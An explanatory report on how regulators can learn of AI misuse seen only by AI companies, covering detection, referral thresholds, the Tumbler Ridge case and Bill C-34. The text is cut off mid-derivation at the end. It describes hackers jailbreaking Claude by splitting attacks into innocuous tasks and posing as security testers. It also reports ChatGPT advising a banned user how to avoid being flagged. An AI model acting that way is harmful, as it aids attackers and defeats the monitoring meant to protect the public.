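# How regulators can learn about AI misuse that only AI companies observe

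## What do AI companies see of misuse that regulators do not?

Most people use large AI models through a service that the model's maker runs, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. Their messages and the model's replies pass through computers that the company controls, so the company can keep both sides of the exchange, the account details and any alerts from its monitoring software. A regulator, meaning a public authority responsible for limiting the harm people do with such models, has none of these records at first. It learns of a case if the company reports it or if the harm has already come to light elsewhere.

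Economists call this an information asymmetry, in which one party knows relevant facts that the other cannot observe. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes an "inherent information deficit between industry and government". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, found similar deficits and recommended a "trust but verify" approach.

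Here, a developer is a company that builds an AI model and serves it to users. The European Union's AI Act calls this company a "provider" and uses "deployer" for an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, such as a bank that screens loan applications with one. In the industry, however, "deploying" a model often just means releasing it. Misuse means a person or group using a model to cause or prepare harm, and excludes harm that the model causes through its own failure.

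*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) divides AI incidents into harm events and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. It adds that experts had not agreed on a definition of "incident" as of July 2025. The distinction matters for misuse because a harm event usually leaves traces outside the company, such as a victim or a police file. If a man plans an attack with a chatbot and the company bans him before he acts, the only trace may be on the company's servers. Public databases do not fill this gap. Kolt and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database, which has more than 2,000 reports, covers tangible harms and leaves out near misses.

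### How a company comes to know

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the steps for handling violent threats, and the steps for other kinds of misuse are much the same. Software first scans what users write, using classifiers (programs trained to sort text into categories), reasoning models and lists of blocked terms. It also uses hash-matching to compare the digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known illegal images. Users and outsiders can also report violations, as OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* explains.

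Businesses that build their own products on a model send requests through an API, an interface between programs. The AI company monitors these businesses more than their individual users. OpenAI sorts requests to its GPT-5 model by risk, and an organisation that repeatedly sends requests rated high-risk gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, OpenAI ends the whole organisation's access.

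Trained staff then read the flagged conversation in context. They may find a violation, escalate the case for closer review or dismiss it. They depend heavily on the software that flags conversations. OpenAI states in its account of its work against child abuse that expert review "occurs only when a classifier flags potential abuse". As a partial exception, OpenAI also employs investigators who search for particular kinds of abuse, such as scams.

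Investigators at AI companies can connect accounts, which a reviewer with only one conversation cannot do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several clusters of criminals, each with its own tools and routines, that the company suspects belong to the ShinyHunters extortion group. Anthropic compared their methods and aims, and on that basis treated them as one operation. Someone reading a single account might have seen only a programmer searching app code for passwords.

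Finally, the company can warn the user, restrict or close the account, close the same person's other accounts, or tell someone outside the company. OpenAI notifies police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Only OpenAI and the user know about most of its enforcement, including bans for violence.

| Step | What the company then holds | Who outside normally sees it |
|---|---|---|
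| A user talks to the model | Messages, replies, account details | Nobody |
| Software flags the conversation | The flag and a risk score | Nobody |
| Staff review it | Their decision, including a decision to dismiss | Nobody, unless the company acts on it |
| Investigators link accounts | A picture of a whole operation | Authorities and other companies, where the company shares it; the public, in selected cases |
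| The company acts | Bans, appeals, referrals | The user; police in referred cases; the public, as totals |

Child sexual abuse material is a special case because developers report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American clearing house. OpenAI says NCMEC reviews the reports and passes them to law enforcement.

Authorities can also request user data from AI companies. OpenAI discloses it to governments only under valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. In the second half of 2025, it received 75 requests for the content of conversations and disclosed data in response to 62 of them, covering 84 accounts. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 content requests for the first half of 2026. Such requests suit investigators who already have a suspect, but they are of little use to a regulator looking for misuse that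 nobody has noticed yet, because each request has to start from an account or person.

The records also expire. When Anthropic's systems flag a conversation as a violation, the company keeps it for up to two years and the risk scores for up to seven. When a business customer deletes an ordinary chat, Anthropic removes it from storage within 30 days. OpenAI also keeps short safety summaries of earlier conversations for a limited time. Misuse that the software missed may therefore be unrecoverable within weeks, even by the company.

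### Where cases drop out

Between an act of misuse and any response by the state lies a chain: the misuse occurs, the company detects it, staff judge it serious, the company reports it, and an authority acts. Cases drop out at every link. If *N* is the number of cases that occur, and *d*, *s* and *r* are the shares that survive detection, judgement and reporting, then the authority receives

*N* × *d* × *s* × *r*

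reports. It sees the product and none of the four factors.

Two companies can send a regulator the same number of reports even if one has twenty times as much misuse as the other. Suppose one company has 10,000 cases of misuse a year and detects 5% of them, while another has 500 cases and detects them all. Each detects 500 cases. If both judge a fifth of those serious and report half of the serious ones, each sends 50 reports. A third company that runs no detection would send none, so it would look the safest of the three if the regulator judged by the number of reports.

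For the first half of 2025, Anthropic described only hash-matching as its means of finding child abuse images, and hash-matching finds only images that somebody has already catalogued. It later added a classifier for new material. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic made 15,079 reports to NCMEC, and 2,018 of them, about 13%, came from that classifier. Those 2,018 reports don't show whether users' behavior had worsened, because Anthropic had not looked for new material before.

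Some cases also go unreported because someone at the company judges that they don't warrant a report. Before the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada, OpenAI saw a warning and did not tell the police. A lower threshold for reporting would have caught more such cases, but it would also have produced more false alarms.

A case that an AI company reports can reach local police with part of the conversation missing. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese report based on *USA Today*, describes one example. A 25-year-old man in Florida began writing to ChatGPT about a break-up in March 2026 and moved on to threats to rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI informed the FBI. In May federal agents gave the Palm Beach County sheriff's office two months of his messages. Deputies checked on the woman and arrested him that month. In August he pleaded guilty to three felonies and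 received eight years' probation. The deputy who read the file said it contained the man's messages but none of ChatGPT's replies.

Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that a defence lawyer in Brazil has made the same complaint about another referral. The model's replies may matter little for an arrest, but they matter most to a regulator because only they show whether the model refused, calmed the user down or helped him plan.

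### Counts without a denominator

Companies do publish totals. OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. As Rijo points out, it did not give a figure for earlier quarters or say how many users or conversations the referrals came from. It also did not say how many referrals led to arrests.

The number of referrals has to be compared with a total, and the right total depends on the question. Referrals per million users would show how rare such cases are. Referrals as a share of the cases that staff escalated would show how high the company sets its bar for calling the police. For example, 200 referrals in a quarter would be most of the cases if staff had escalated 250, but would mean a very high bar if they had escalated 20,000.

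Anthropic's ban figures are even harder to interpret. The company closed 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024, 690,000 in the first half of 2025, and 1.45 million in the second half of 2025. In the first half of 2026 it closed 11.4 million, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. More customers, better detection, a stricter policy, or a few groups opening millions of fake accounts could explain the jump. Anthropic does not publish its total number of users alongside the figure. A ban is also not necessarily a case of misuse, because the company closes accounts for breaching its terms of service or for connecting from countries where it does not offer Claude.

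The appeals figures don't show whether bans became less accurate. In the second half of 2024, users filed 36,000 appeals and Anthropic reversed 1,500 bans, or about 4% of the number of appeals. In the first half of 2026, users filed 398,000 appeals and it reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11%. Bans may have become less accurate, but the percentage would also rise if Anthropic became more generous on appeal, and people who appeal are not a random sample of people with closed accounts.

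Report counts are also an unreliable way to compare companies. OpenAI filed 126,597 reports with NCMEC in the first half of 2026, more than eight times as many as Anthropic, but the two companies differ in how many people use their products and what those people upload. OpenAI also says that it may file several reports about one user or image, and that its total includes follow-up reports.

Even the number of flagged conversations per million would not measure how common misuse is, because it reflects the rate of misuse multiplied by the share that the company catches. To separate the two, somebody would have to read a sample of the conversations that no system flagged.

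### What the developer cannot see

Some misuse never reaches the developer's servers. Kolt and colleagues distinguish companies that offer their models only through an API, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, from organisations that publish the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot see conversations and so cannot flag or report them.

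The company processes other conversations without keeping them. In June 2026 Anthropic began to require 30 days' retention of data for its most capable class of models. The company already kept conversations from consumer plans for safety purposes, so those plans did not change. The rule was aimed at organisations, whose terms for all other models stayed the same. The need for the rule suggests that Anthropic had been keeping less data from some business customers, and presumably still does for its other models.

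Attackers can also hide their identity by using someone else's account. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates stole AI access keys from their victims' software suppliers and used one of them for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, sending requests under a legitimate customer's credentials.

AI companies also see little of what happens after a conversation ends. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes fraudsters who wrote their messages with ChatGPT and reached their targets by text message, social media posts and advertisements. OpenAI can read the messages written with ChatGPT, but the victim's bank is more likely to know what the victim lost. Anthropic's investigators are in a similar position on some points. They report that the intruders at an energy company "claimed" to be able to control the charging of customers' electric cars remotely, but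 they don't say whether the claim was true.

### Warnings, trends and evidence

"Misuse data" covers three different needs, and a regulator that asks for one kind may get nothing useful for the others.

To stop an imminent attack, an authority needs a name or location and the threatening words within hours. Companies will normally send these to the police, and a regulator may never hear of the case. OpenAI's 200 referrals were of this kind, and Anthropic makes them too. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a felony charge against a Florida woman who had told Claude about her violent ideas.

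To understand trends, regulators need almost the opposite. Names are unnecessary, and a delay of some months does little damage. But the company must define its categories the same way from one period to the next, give denominators, and say when its detection methods changed. Detailed case studies help in part. Anthropic's report covers seven areas of harm, from cyberattacks to biological misuse, and readers can learn a great deal from it about what attackers can now do, but little about how often they do it. Anthropic more or less concedes this when it says that its cases "aren't typical misuse".

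Enforcement against a developer requires a third set of records, the one outsiders see least. To show that a company neglected a duty, a regulator would have to establish what the software flagged, who read it, when, and why they took no action. The dismissed cases matter most, and they appear in no referral or published case study. Retention periods also limit this evidence. If Anthropic deletes a flagged chat after two years and keeps the score for seven, an investigator who arrives in the third year can prove that the system flagged the chat but cannot read it.

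A single reporting channel will struggle to serve all of these needs. Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and found few that pursued both learning and accountability, because the two goals tend to require opposite designs. People report their own mistakes more freely to a body that cannot fine them. Wei and Heim suggest that governments with both aims may have to build separate systems, such as a voluntary one for sharing lessons and another that lets citizens' complaints trigger an audit.

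## What happened when OpenAI saw a warning and did not tell the police?

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence but had not told the police.

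The public learned of the closed account from *The Wall Street Journal*, ten days after the killings. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the attacker's identity was public, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian law clinic. Federal ministers then called the company to Ottawa. Two days after the meeting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI.

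### The decision in June 2025

O'Leary wrote that an automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policies and whether to refer the account to law enforcement. OpenAI banned the account for a policy violation but did not refer it because, in O'Leary's words, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning that met our threshold".

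She did not mention any disagreement among the staff, but the *Journal* had reported one. According to The Peak's *OpenAI under fire for not reporting Tumbler Ridge shooter*, the newspaper found that several employees urged senior leaders to alert the Canadian police, and that some of them read the conversations as showing an intent to commit real violence. OpenAI's systems had flagged the conversations several times that month, according to *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026), a memo to the ministers from two McGill University researchers.

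The people suing OpenAI allege that two employees who reviewed the account believed the user posed a credible threat of serious physical harm, and that both recommended contacting Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). No court has tested this claim. OpenAI has confirmed that the account was flagged, reviewed and banned, and that it did not refer the case to the police. It maintains that the case did not meet its threshold for referral.

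If the reviewers recommended a referral and someone above them refused, the fault lies in how OpenAI makes such decisions, and a better-worded threshold might not have helped. If the reviewers themselves concluded that the conversations did not meet the threshold, the threshold was the problem. OpenAI's internal records from June 2025 would probably show which version is right.

No law set OpenAI's threshold for telling the police. Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, told reporters in February that every AI company sets its own policy on when to inform the police, the radio station 620 CKRM reported. Canada had earlier considered legislating but had not done so.

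The ban also failed to keep her off ChatGPT, because she opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who come back, but the company discovered this account only after her name became public. It then gave the account to the police.

### How OpenAI changed its threshold

O'Leary's letter described new criteria for referrals to the police. OpenAI had worked with experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement to decide when a conversation amounts to "an imminent and credible risk". The company had also made the criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. Under the new protocol, she wrote, OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June.

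The change from "planning" to "risk" is significant because a test for planning depends on what the user chooses to type. Someone who writes for weeks about shootings but never names a school or a date could fall short of that test and still meet one for risk. The newer test catches more such people, but also leaves more to the judgement of whoever reads the conversation.

O'Leary dated the work with experts to "several months" before her letter, so at least some of it probably came before the killings. OpenAI may therefore have begun to loosen its criteria while the June case was in its files, already closed under the old ones. She did not mention any review of past cases. On 5 March, Solomon asked OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reassess whether to refer it to the RCMP, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*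 (Osman, 2026).

In the letter, the company also promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, get better at detecting repeat offenders, and periodically reassess the thresholds at which its software flags possible violence. After Solomon spoke with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, the company agreed to bring Canadian experts in mental health and law into the office that assesses threats, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI violated Canadian privacy laws, federal and provincial watchdogs say*.

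Canada obtained all this by asking, and the letter gave the government no say over the threshold and no way to check how staff apply it. OpenAI remained free to tighten the criteria again. Outsiders cannot measure the effect of the change, because OpenAI published no earlier figure to compare with its 200 referrals.

### The case for OpenAI's caution

OpenAI had reasons to hesitate. Hundreds of millions of people use its products, and O'Leary wrote that referrals involve "complex, challenging decisions" between users' privacy and public safety. Many people write about violence because they are working on a novel, angry, or unwell. A low threshold for referrals would send police to the homes of some people who were never going to hurt anyone, and a visit from armed officers can itself harm a teenager in distress.

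Hindsight also distorts the case. People now read the June conversations knowing what happened in February, which the reviewers did not know. The public also never hears about users who wrote similar things and then did nothing. Setting a sensible threshold for telling the police requires knowing how often such conversations lead to violence, and a single case cannot show that.

It is uncertain whether a referral would have saved anyone. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said in February only that it "looks like" OpenAI had the opportunity to prevent the killings (Lethbridge Herald, 2026). Police might have visited and found no grounds to act. Authorities are also examining what mental health support the attacker had and how she got access to weapons in the home.

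The defence is weaker if OpenAI's own reviewers did recommend a referral, since they had read the conversations and judged them without hindsight. The company has also moved away from its original position. *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy* (Ali, 2026) reports that Altman wrote in April that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", and that Eby called the apology "grossly insufficient".

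These arguments concern what a company should tell the police about a user who has not yet hurt anyone. They give much less reason to withhold records from a regulator after eight people have died.

### What journalists reported about the chats

For seven months the public knew little about the conversations beyond their subject. Then, on 24 September, the American magazine *Mother Jones* published an article by Mark Follman, who had reviewed what he called "significant portions" of the attacker's ChatGPT history and spoken to people with knowledge of the matter. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) describes his findings. The attacker's two ChatGPT accounts contained discussions of firearms and explosives, long fantasies about mass killing, and talk of becoming notorious. ChatGPT sometimes refused to engage, but she often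 got round the refusals.

Follman reports that the banned user told ChatGPT, from her second account, what had happened to her first. The chatbot explained why OpenAI's systems had flagged her and suggested how to avoid being flagged again. If that is accurate, OpenAI's product helped a banned user evade the monitoring that the company relies on to find such users. A regulator would very much want to know this, but could not learn it from the referral figures that OpenAI publishes.

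Follman also asked OpenAI whether its systems ever flagged the second account and, if so, what the company did. OpenAI declined to answer his questions. The answer would show whether the software missed her the second time or people saw another warning and again decided not to refer her to the police.

### The authorities ask for the records

British Columbia had no regulator for AI misuse, so its privacy commissioner tried to get the facts. *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that in February the commissioner's office asked OpenAI about its "policies, practices, and the specific interactions that its applications had" with the attacker. The office says the company did not comply. It opened a formal investigation in June and in September ordered OpenAI to produce the information. In October it announced that OpenAI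 had asked the B.C. Supreme Court for a judicial review, in which a judge decides whether a public body acted lawfully. The office had announced no outcome by late November, nine months after its first request.

Even a victory in court might leave open why OpenAI did not call the police. The commissioner's office enforces privacy law, so it is investigating how ChatGPT used personal information in its responses and whether that use was appropriate, "including the potential for responses to influence behaviour". The policies the office has requested may still help explain why OpenAI did not make the call.

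Privacy investigations can also be slow. OIPC's list of announcements, *Newsroom*, shows that the office joined three other Canadian regulators in a separate investigation of ChatGPT in May 2023 and that they published their findings three years later, in May 2026. They concluded that OpenAI had violated several privacy laws.

The provincial government hired lawyers in British Columbia and California in the summer, and in September it sued OpenAI for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). The same week, the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said she had asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code, which provinces cannot amend, to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026).

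By mid-November OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits in a federal court in California, from victims' families, survivors, the province and the local school district. The company asked the judge to dismiss them all. It argued that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, covers conversations with chatbots. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, had cited a California ruling that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

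OpenAI also tried to keep the chat logs sealed, and on 3 December it largely lost. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), Judge Corley ordered that the logs be released on 8 December with narrow redactions. Conversations about weapons and explosives will be withheld. OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law, the ongoing RCMP investigation, and an American statute restricting disclosure of electronic communications. Corley noted that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy, and that the province opposed it. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the American statute applies to ChatGPT.

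The plaintiffs had requested the redactions, which suggests that they had already seen the logs. If so, British Columbia learned more by suing OpenAI than its privacy commissioner had by ordering the company to hand over documents. Lawsuits are a poor substitute for regulation, however, because they usually begin after someone has been hurt and cover only the cases that victims know about. The logs also contain only the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT, so they would not show what OpenAI's reviewers thought of them. If the judge dismisses the suits, the plaintiffs may never get the internal records that would.

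### What Bill C-34 would change

On 10 June 2026 the federal government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. It would regulate chatbots as well as social media and create a Digital Safety Commission to enforce the rules. According to *Everything All At Once* (Geist, 2026), by a law professor at the University of Ottawa, the bill applies to AI systems capable of simulating "a sustained human-like relationship" with a user, a definition that would cover ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

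The bill would not require companies to notify the police, but they would have to publish digital safety plans that disclose "the criteria and processes, if any," by which they decide whether to notify law enforcement of a risk of death or serious injury. They would also have to state how many notifications they made and in what circumstances. Because of the words "if any", a company with no criteria could apparently comply by saying so. A statutory review after five years would consider whether to make notification compulsory.

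The Commission would get more than these totals. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) says the plans must also include risk assessments, evidence on whether safety measures work, statistics on flagged content, and an inventory of the electronic data a service holds. The Commission could summon witnesses, receive evidence and issue orders enforceable in the Federal Court. It could also give accredited researchers access to companies' data. Penalties would reach 10 million Canadian dollars or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater, and courts could impose higher fines for the most serious offences. But companies would not have to report individual incidents to the Commission, so it would need some other reason to ask about a particular case.

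If the bill had been in force in June 2025, ChatGPT would have had to break off the conversation as soon as the user expressed an intention to commit an act that could cause death or serious injury, and direct her to a crisis service with a human available. Software would have had to decide immediately whether her messages expressed such an intention, which is close to the question on which OpenAI's staff reportedly disagreed. OpenAI would also have had to publish its referral criteria, so critics could have challenged the "planning" test before anyone died. Nobody outside the company would have heard about her account, but after the killings the Commission could have demanded the records under a law written for that purpose.

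The bill would also let companies decide how much to search for harmful content. According to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance*, another law firm's summary, operators would have no duty to search for it proactively, although regulations may require technology that blocks child abuse images. A company could therefore still lower its published numbers by searching less.

Sharma thinks the main thing missing from the bill is a common rule on referrals. In her response for the province, she welcomed the bill but said it "does fall short of our government's ask for a clear national reporting threshold" (Government of British Columbia, 2026). Marc Miller, the federal minister behind the bill, told her that the government wants guidelines on what platforms should report, according to Fraser Valley Today. Guidelines would give companies a common standard, but they would probably be harder to enforce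 than a duty written into the law.

Other critics worry about too much reporting. Geist thinks the government was right to leave out mandatory reporting, which he argues would undermine privacy and encourage companies to watch their users. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* predicts that even the present bill will have this effect, because companies facing unclear duties and large penalties will monitor more conversations and report more of them to the police. That is plausible, but the pressure would come from the bill's broader duties to reduce harm, since the section on police notification requires only disclosure.

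Much of the bill's effect depends on rules that do not exist yet. Geist told a parliamentary committee on 1 December that the bill leaves 50 key decisions to be made later, 19 by the cabinet and 31 by the Commission (*Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, 2026). By 5 December the committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to take up amendments in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). The government has a majority, so it can reject any amendment. DLA Piper expects that even if the bill passes quickly, it could take years for every provision to come into force.

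## What do companies disclose by choice, and why not more?

For now, much of what outsiders know about AI misuse comes from reports that companies publish voluntarily. OpenAI has published them every few months since February 2024. Anthropic published three in 2025 and another in September 2026. Google and Microsoft also report on AI misuse, mainly through teams that tracked hackers long before ChatGPT.

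The reports use a format from the cybersecurity industry. Analysts pick a group of attackers, give it a code name, describe its methods and explain what the company did about it. OpenAI's February 2026 report has eight such case studies: three on scams, four on covert influence operations and one on what the company calls "virtual targeting".

### An espionage campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its tool for programmers, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful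 intrusions".

The hackers had built software that divided an attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a stolen password, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The hackers also told Claude they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences.

Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing code to exploit it and exploring the network behind it. The human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. But Claude sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a discovery.

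Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign and banned accounts as it found them. It alerted the authorities and some of the affected organisations, and disclosed the campaign publicly in November.

Anthropic wrote far more about the attack than about its own detection. It did not say how many accounts it banned or when the hackers started, only that they escaped notice "for long enough to launch their campaign". A regulator judging Anthropic's monitoring would want to know whether that meant days or months.

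The report also gave outsiders too little information to confirm its account. Anthropic understandably did not name the victims, but it did not explain why it blamed the Chinese state. It also left out technical traces, such as internet addresses and malicious files, that other defenders could have looked for in their own records.

Anthropic's report of September 2026 is better in this respect. For a suspected Russian espionage group, Anthropic names the malware and includes technical indicators. Part of that case also has outside support. The group compromised companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and used their systems to send malware to guests, a technique that Microsoft had described in July. Microsoft can see attacks on many victims' computers because it makes their operating system and security software.

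Anthropic chose "the most notable and novel threat activity" for the September report, so a method may drop out of such reports once it is routine, just as more criminals start using it. The company does say that the way the hackers worked in 2025 has spread to "every class of actors we investigated", but a regulator would need to know how many cases there were before and after.

Misuse that companies fail to detect is a harder problem. Anthropic says it found no misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one attempt to copy a model. This is reassuring only if Anthropic's detection works well on those models.

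### Russian and Iranian influence operations

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers two campaigns that hid behind invented people and organisations. In one, operators in Russia ran a fake think tank in Latin America called the Social Research Center and recruited local researchers who apparently did not know who they were working for. Much of the campaign aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators also used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and that officials denied some of their false claims.

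Mostly, though, the operators used ChatGPT to write progress reports for their superiors, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI learned things about the campaign from these reports that it could not have learned from the propaganda alone. But the operators wanted to impress their superiors, and OpenAI found that they had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with. It warned that their claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value".

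Press coverage partly supports one of the Russian operators' claims. They wrote that in May 2026 they had posed as an education authority in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) notes that a Peruvian news outlet had reported on one such event at a school. That report confirms that the event took place, but not that the operators caused it. After the story reached Poland, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country. OpenAI rated the operation 5 on a six-point scale of impact, its highest rating so far.

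The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. OpenAI did not name the outlets, as Antoniuk points out, but reporters found some of them. NPR identified the community section of Daily Kos, an American site, and the British-based Middle East Monitor, where NBC News counted at least 21 articles by four of the fake journalists. Reporters could check this part of OpenAI's account because the articles were public, but they had no comparable public material in the espionage case.

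OpenAI says it has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years. Neither that figure nor its count of police referrals shows how many cases OpenAI missed or left out.

### Which cases companies choose to tell

Some of the cases companies publish serve their own interests. In February 2026, OpenAI described how ChatGPT had refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) is about Chinese interference in the US debate about AI, in which OpenAI has a large stake. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) notes that, in its September report, Anthropic accuses two Chinese competitors,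 Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying its models.

Even if these disclosures are all accurate, a regulator that set its priorities by them would spend a lot of time on foreign propagandists and rival developers, and little on how well American companies handle dangerous users at home. OpenAI published a misuse report in October 2025, four months after it had closed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account, but the public learned of that account from a newspaper.

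Companies also publish unflattering cases. In the espionage report, Anthropic admitted that hackers had fooled Claude into attacking real organisations. The published cases aren't always the most harmful ones either. In August 2026, OpenAI devoted a report to a Russian operation that had reached relatively small audiences but stood out for "its elaborate construction". The operation had produced a website of copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia. Novelty seems to be a large part of why companies publish a case, which is reasonable for readers who want to learn about new methods, but a regulator trying to work out which kinds of misuse do the most damage would choose different cases.

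The companies also decide when to publish. In November 2025, Anthropic said it planned to release such reports "regularly". No law set a deadline, and the next one appeared ten months later.

### What other companies publish

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, compares developers' disclosures twice a year. The table draws on the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, and on Anthropic's September report.

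| Company | Public reports on misuse of its AI models | Stated policy on telling governments |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Regular since February 2024 | No written requirement to notify any outside body |
| Anthropic | March, August and November 2025; September 2026 | Reports within the deadlines set by law |
| Google DeepMind | January 2025 | "Aims" to share information if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk to public safety |
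| Meta | None found | Will send summaries of some risk assessments "as appropriate" |
| xAI | None found | None found |
| Mistral | None found | None found |

The entry for Google is incomplete, because its threat analysts published another report in November 2025. Meta evidently knows how to write such reports. In an earlier edition, the Future of Life Institute found that Meta published quarterly reports about its social media platforms, including on influence operations, but none about its frontier AI models.

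OpenAI publishes more misuse reports than any other company in the table, yet it told the institute in a survey that it has no written policy requiring it to notify anyone outside the company. It could therefore stop publishing them without breaking a promise.

The institute also lists no public misuse reports for three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, but it cites Chinese rules that require companies to report users' misuse to the authorities. A regulator can therefore be well informed even when companies publish nothing, although outsiders cannot tell how well the Chinese rules work.

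"None found" could mean that a company keeps its investigators' findings private or that it has hardly looked. xAI and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, so either could be true of them. In both cases, outsiders can still reveal misuse. Fortune (2026) mentions a Reuters account, based on data from a security company, that Russian-speaking criminals used Cursor, a coding assistant owned by SpaceX, to hack a Belgian chemical company and six other firms this year.

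### Why silence should give a company away

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published versions of an argument that voluntary disclosure should work much better than this. Suppose every company knows its own safety record, which ranges from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), with all values equally likely. A company can prove its record at no cost but cannot fake it, and buyers know that every company has a record.

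If no company publishes its record, buyers assume that each has the average record, 0.5. Every company above 0.5 therefore gains by publishing. The companies that remain silent now average 0.25, and once buyers realise this, those between 0.25 and 0.5 gain by publishing too. The average of the rest falls to 0.125. This continues, without any law requiring disclosure, until only the worst company has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this process "unravelling".

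This argument applies to AI misuse only if everyone agrees on which results are good. Anthropic's count of closed accounts, for example, doesn't show whether its record is good or bad. Before a regulator could wait and treat any company that said nothing as dangerous, companies would need a measure that clearly ranks them, such as the share of harmful conversations in a random sample, with the same definition of "harmful" for everyone.

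Companies also find it difficult to prove that their misuse reports are accurate. Readers usually have only the company's word, whereas buyers in the model can trust whatever a company publishes.

### Why silence often protects it

Ronald Dye, an accounting theorist, showed in 1985 that unravelling can stop early even if proof is free and everyone agrees on the scale. He assumed that some companies have no information to disclose and cannot prove that they have none. A company that knows its record is bad can then stay silent and be mistaken for one that doesn't know its record.

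Suppose the records run from 0 to 1 as before, but only half of the companies have measured theirs. Companies that have measured their records publish good ones and stay silent about bad ones. The cut-off, *t*, is the record at which a company does equally well whether it publishes or stays silent. Buyers treat every silent company as having the average record of the silent group, so *t* must equal that average.

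The silent group has two parts. The companies that never measured make up half of all companies and average 0.5. The measured companies below *t* make up *t*/2 of all companies and average *t*/2. The average over both parts is therefore

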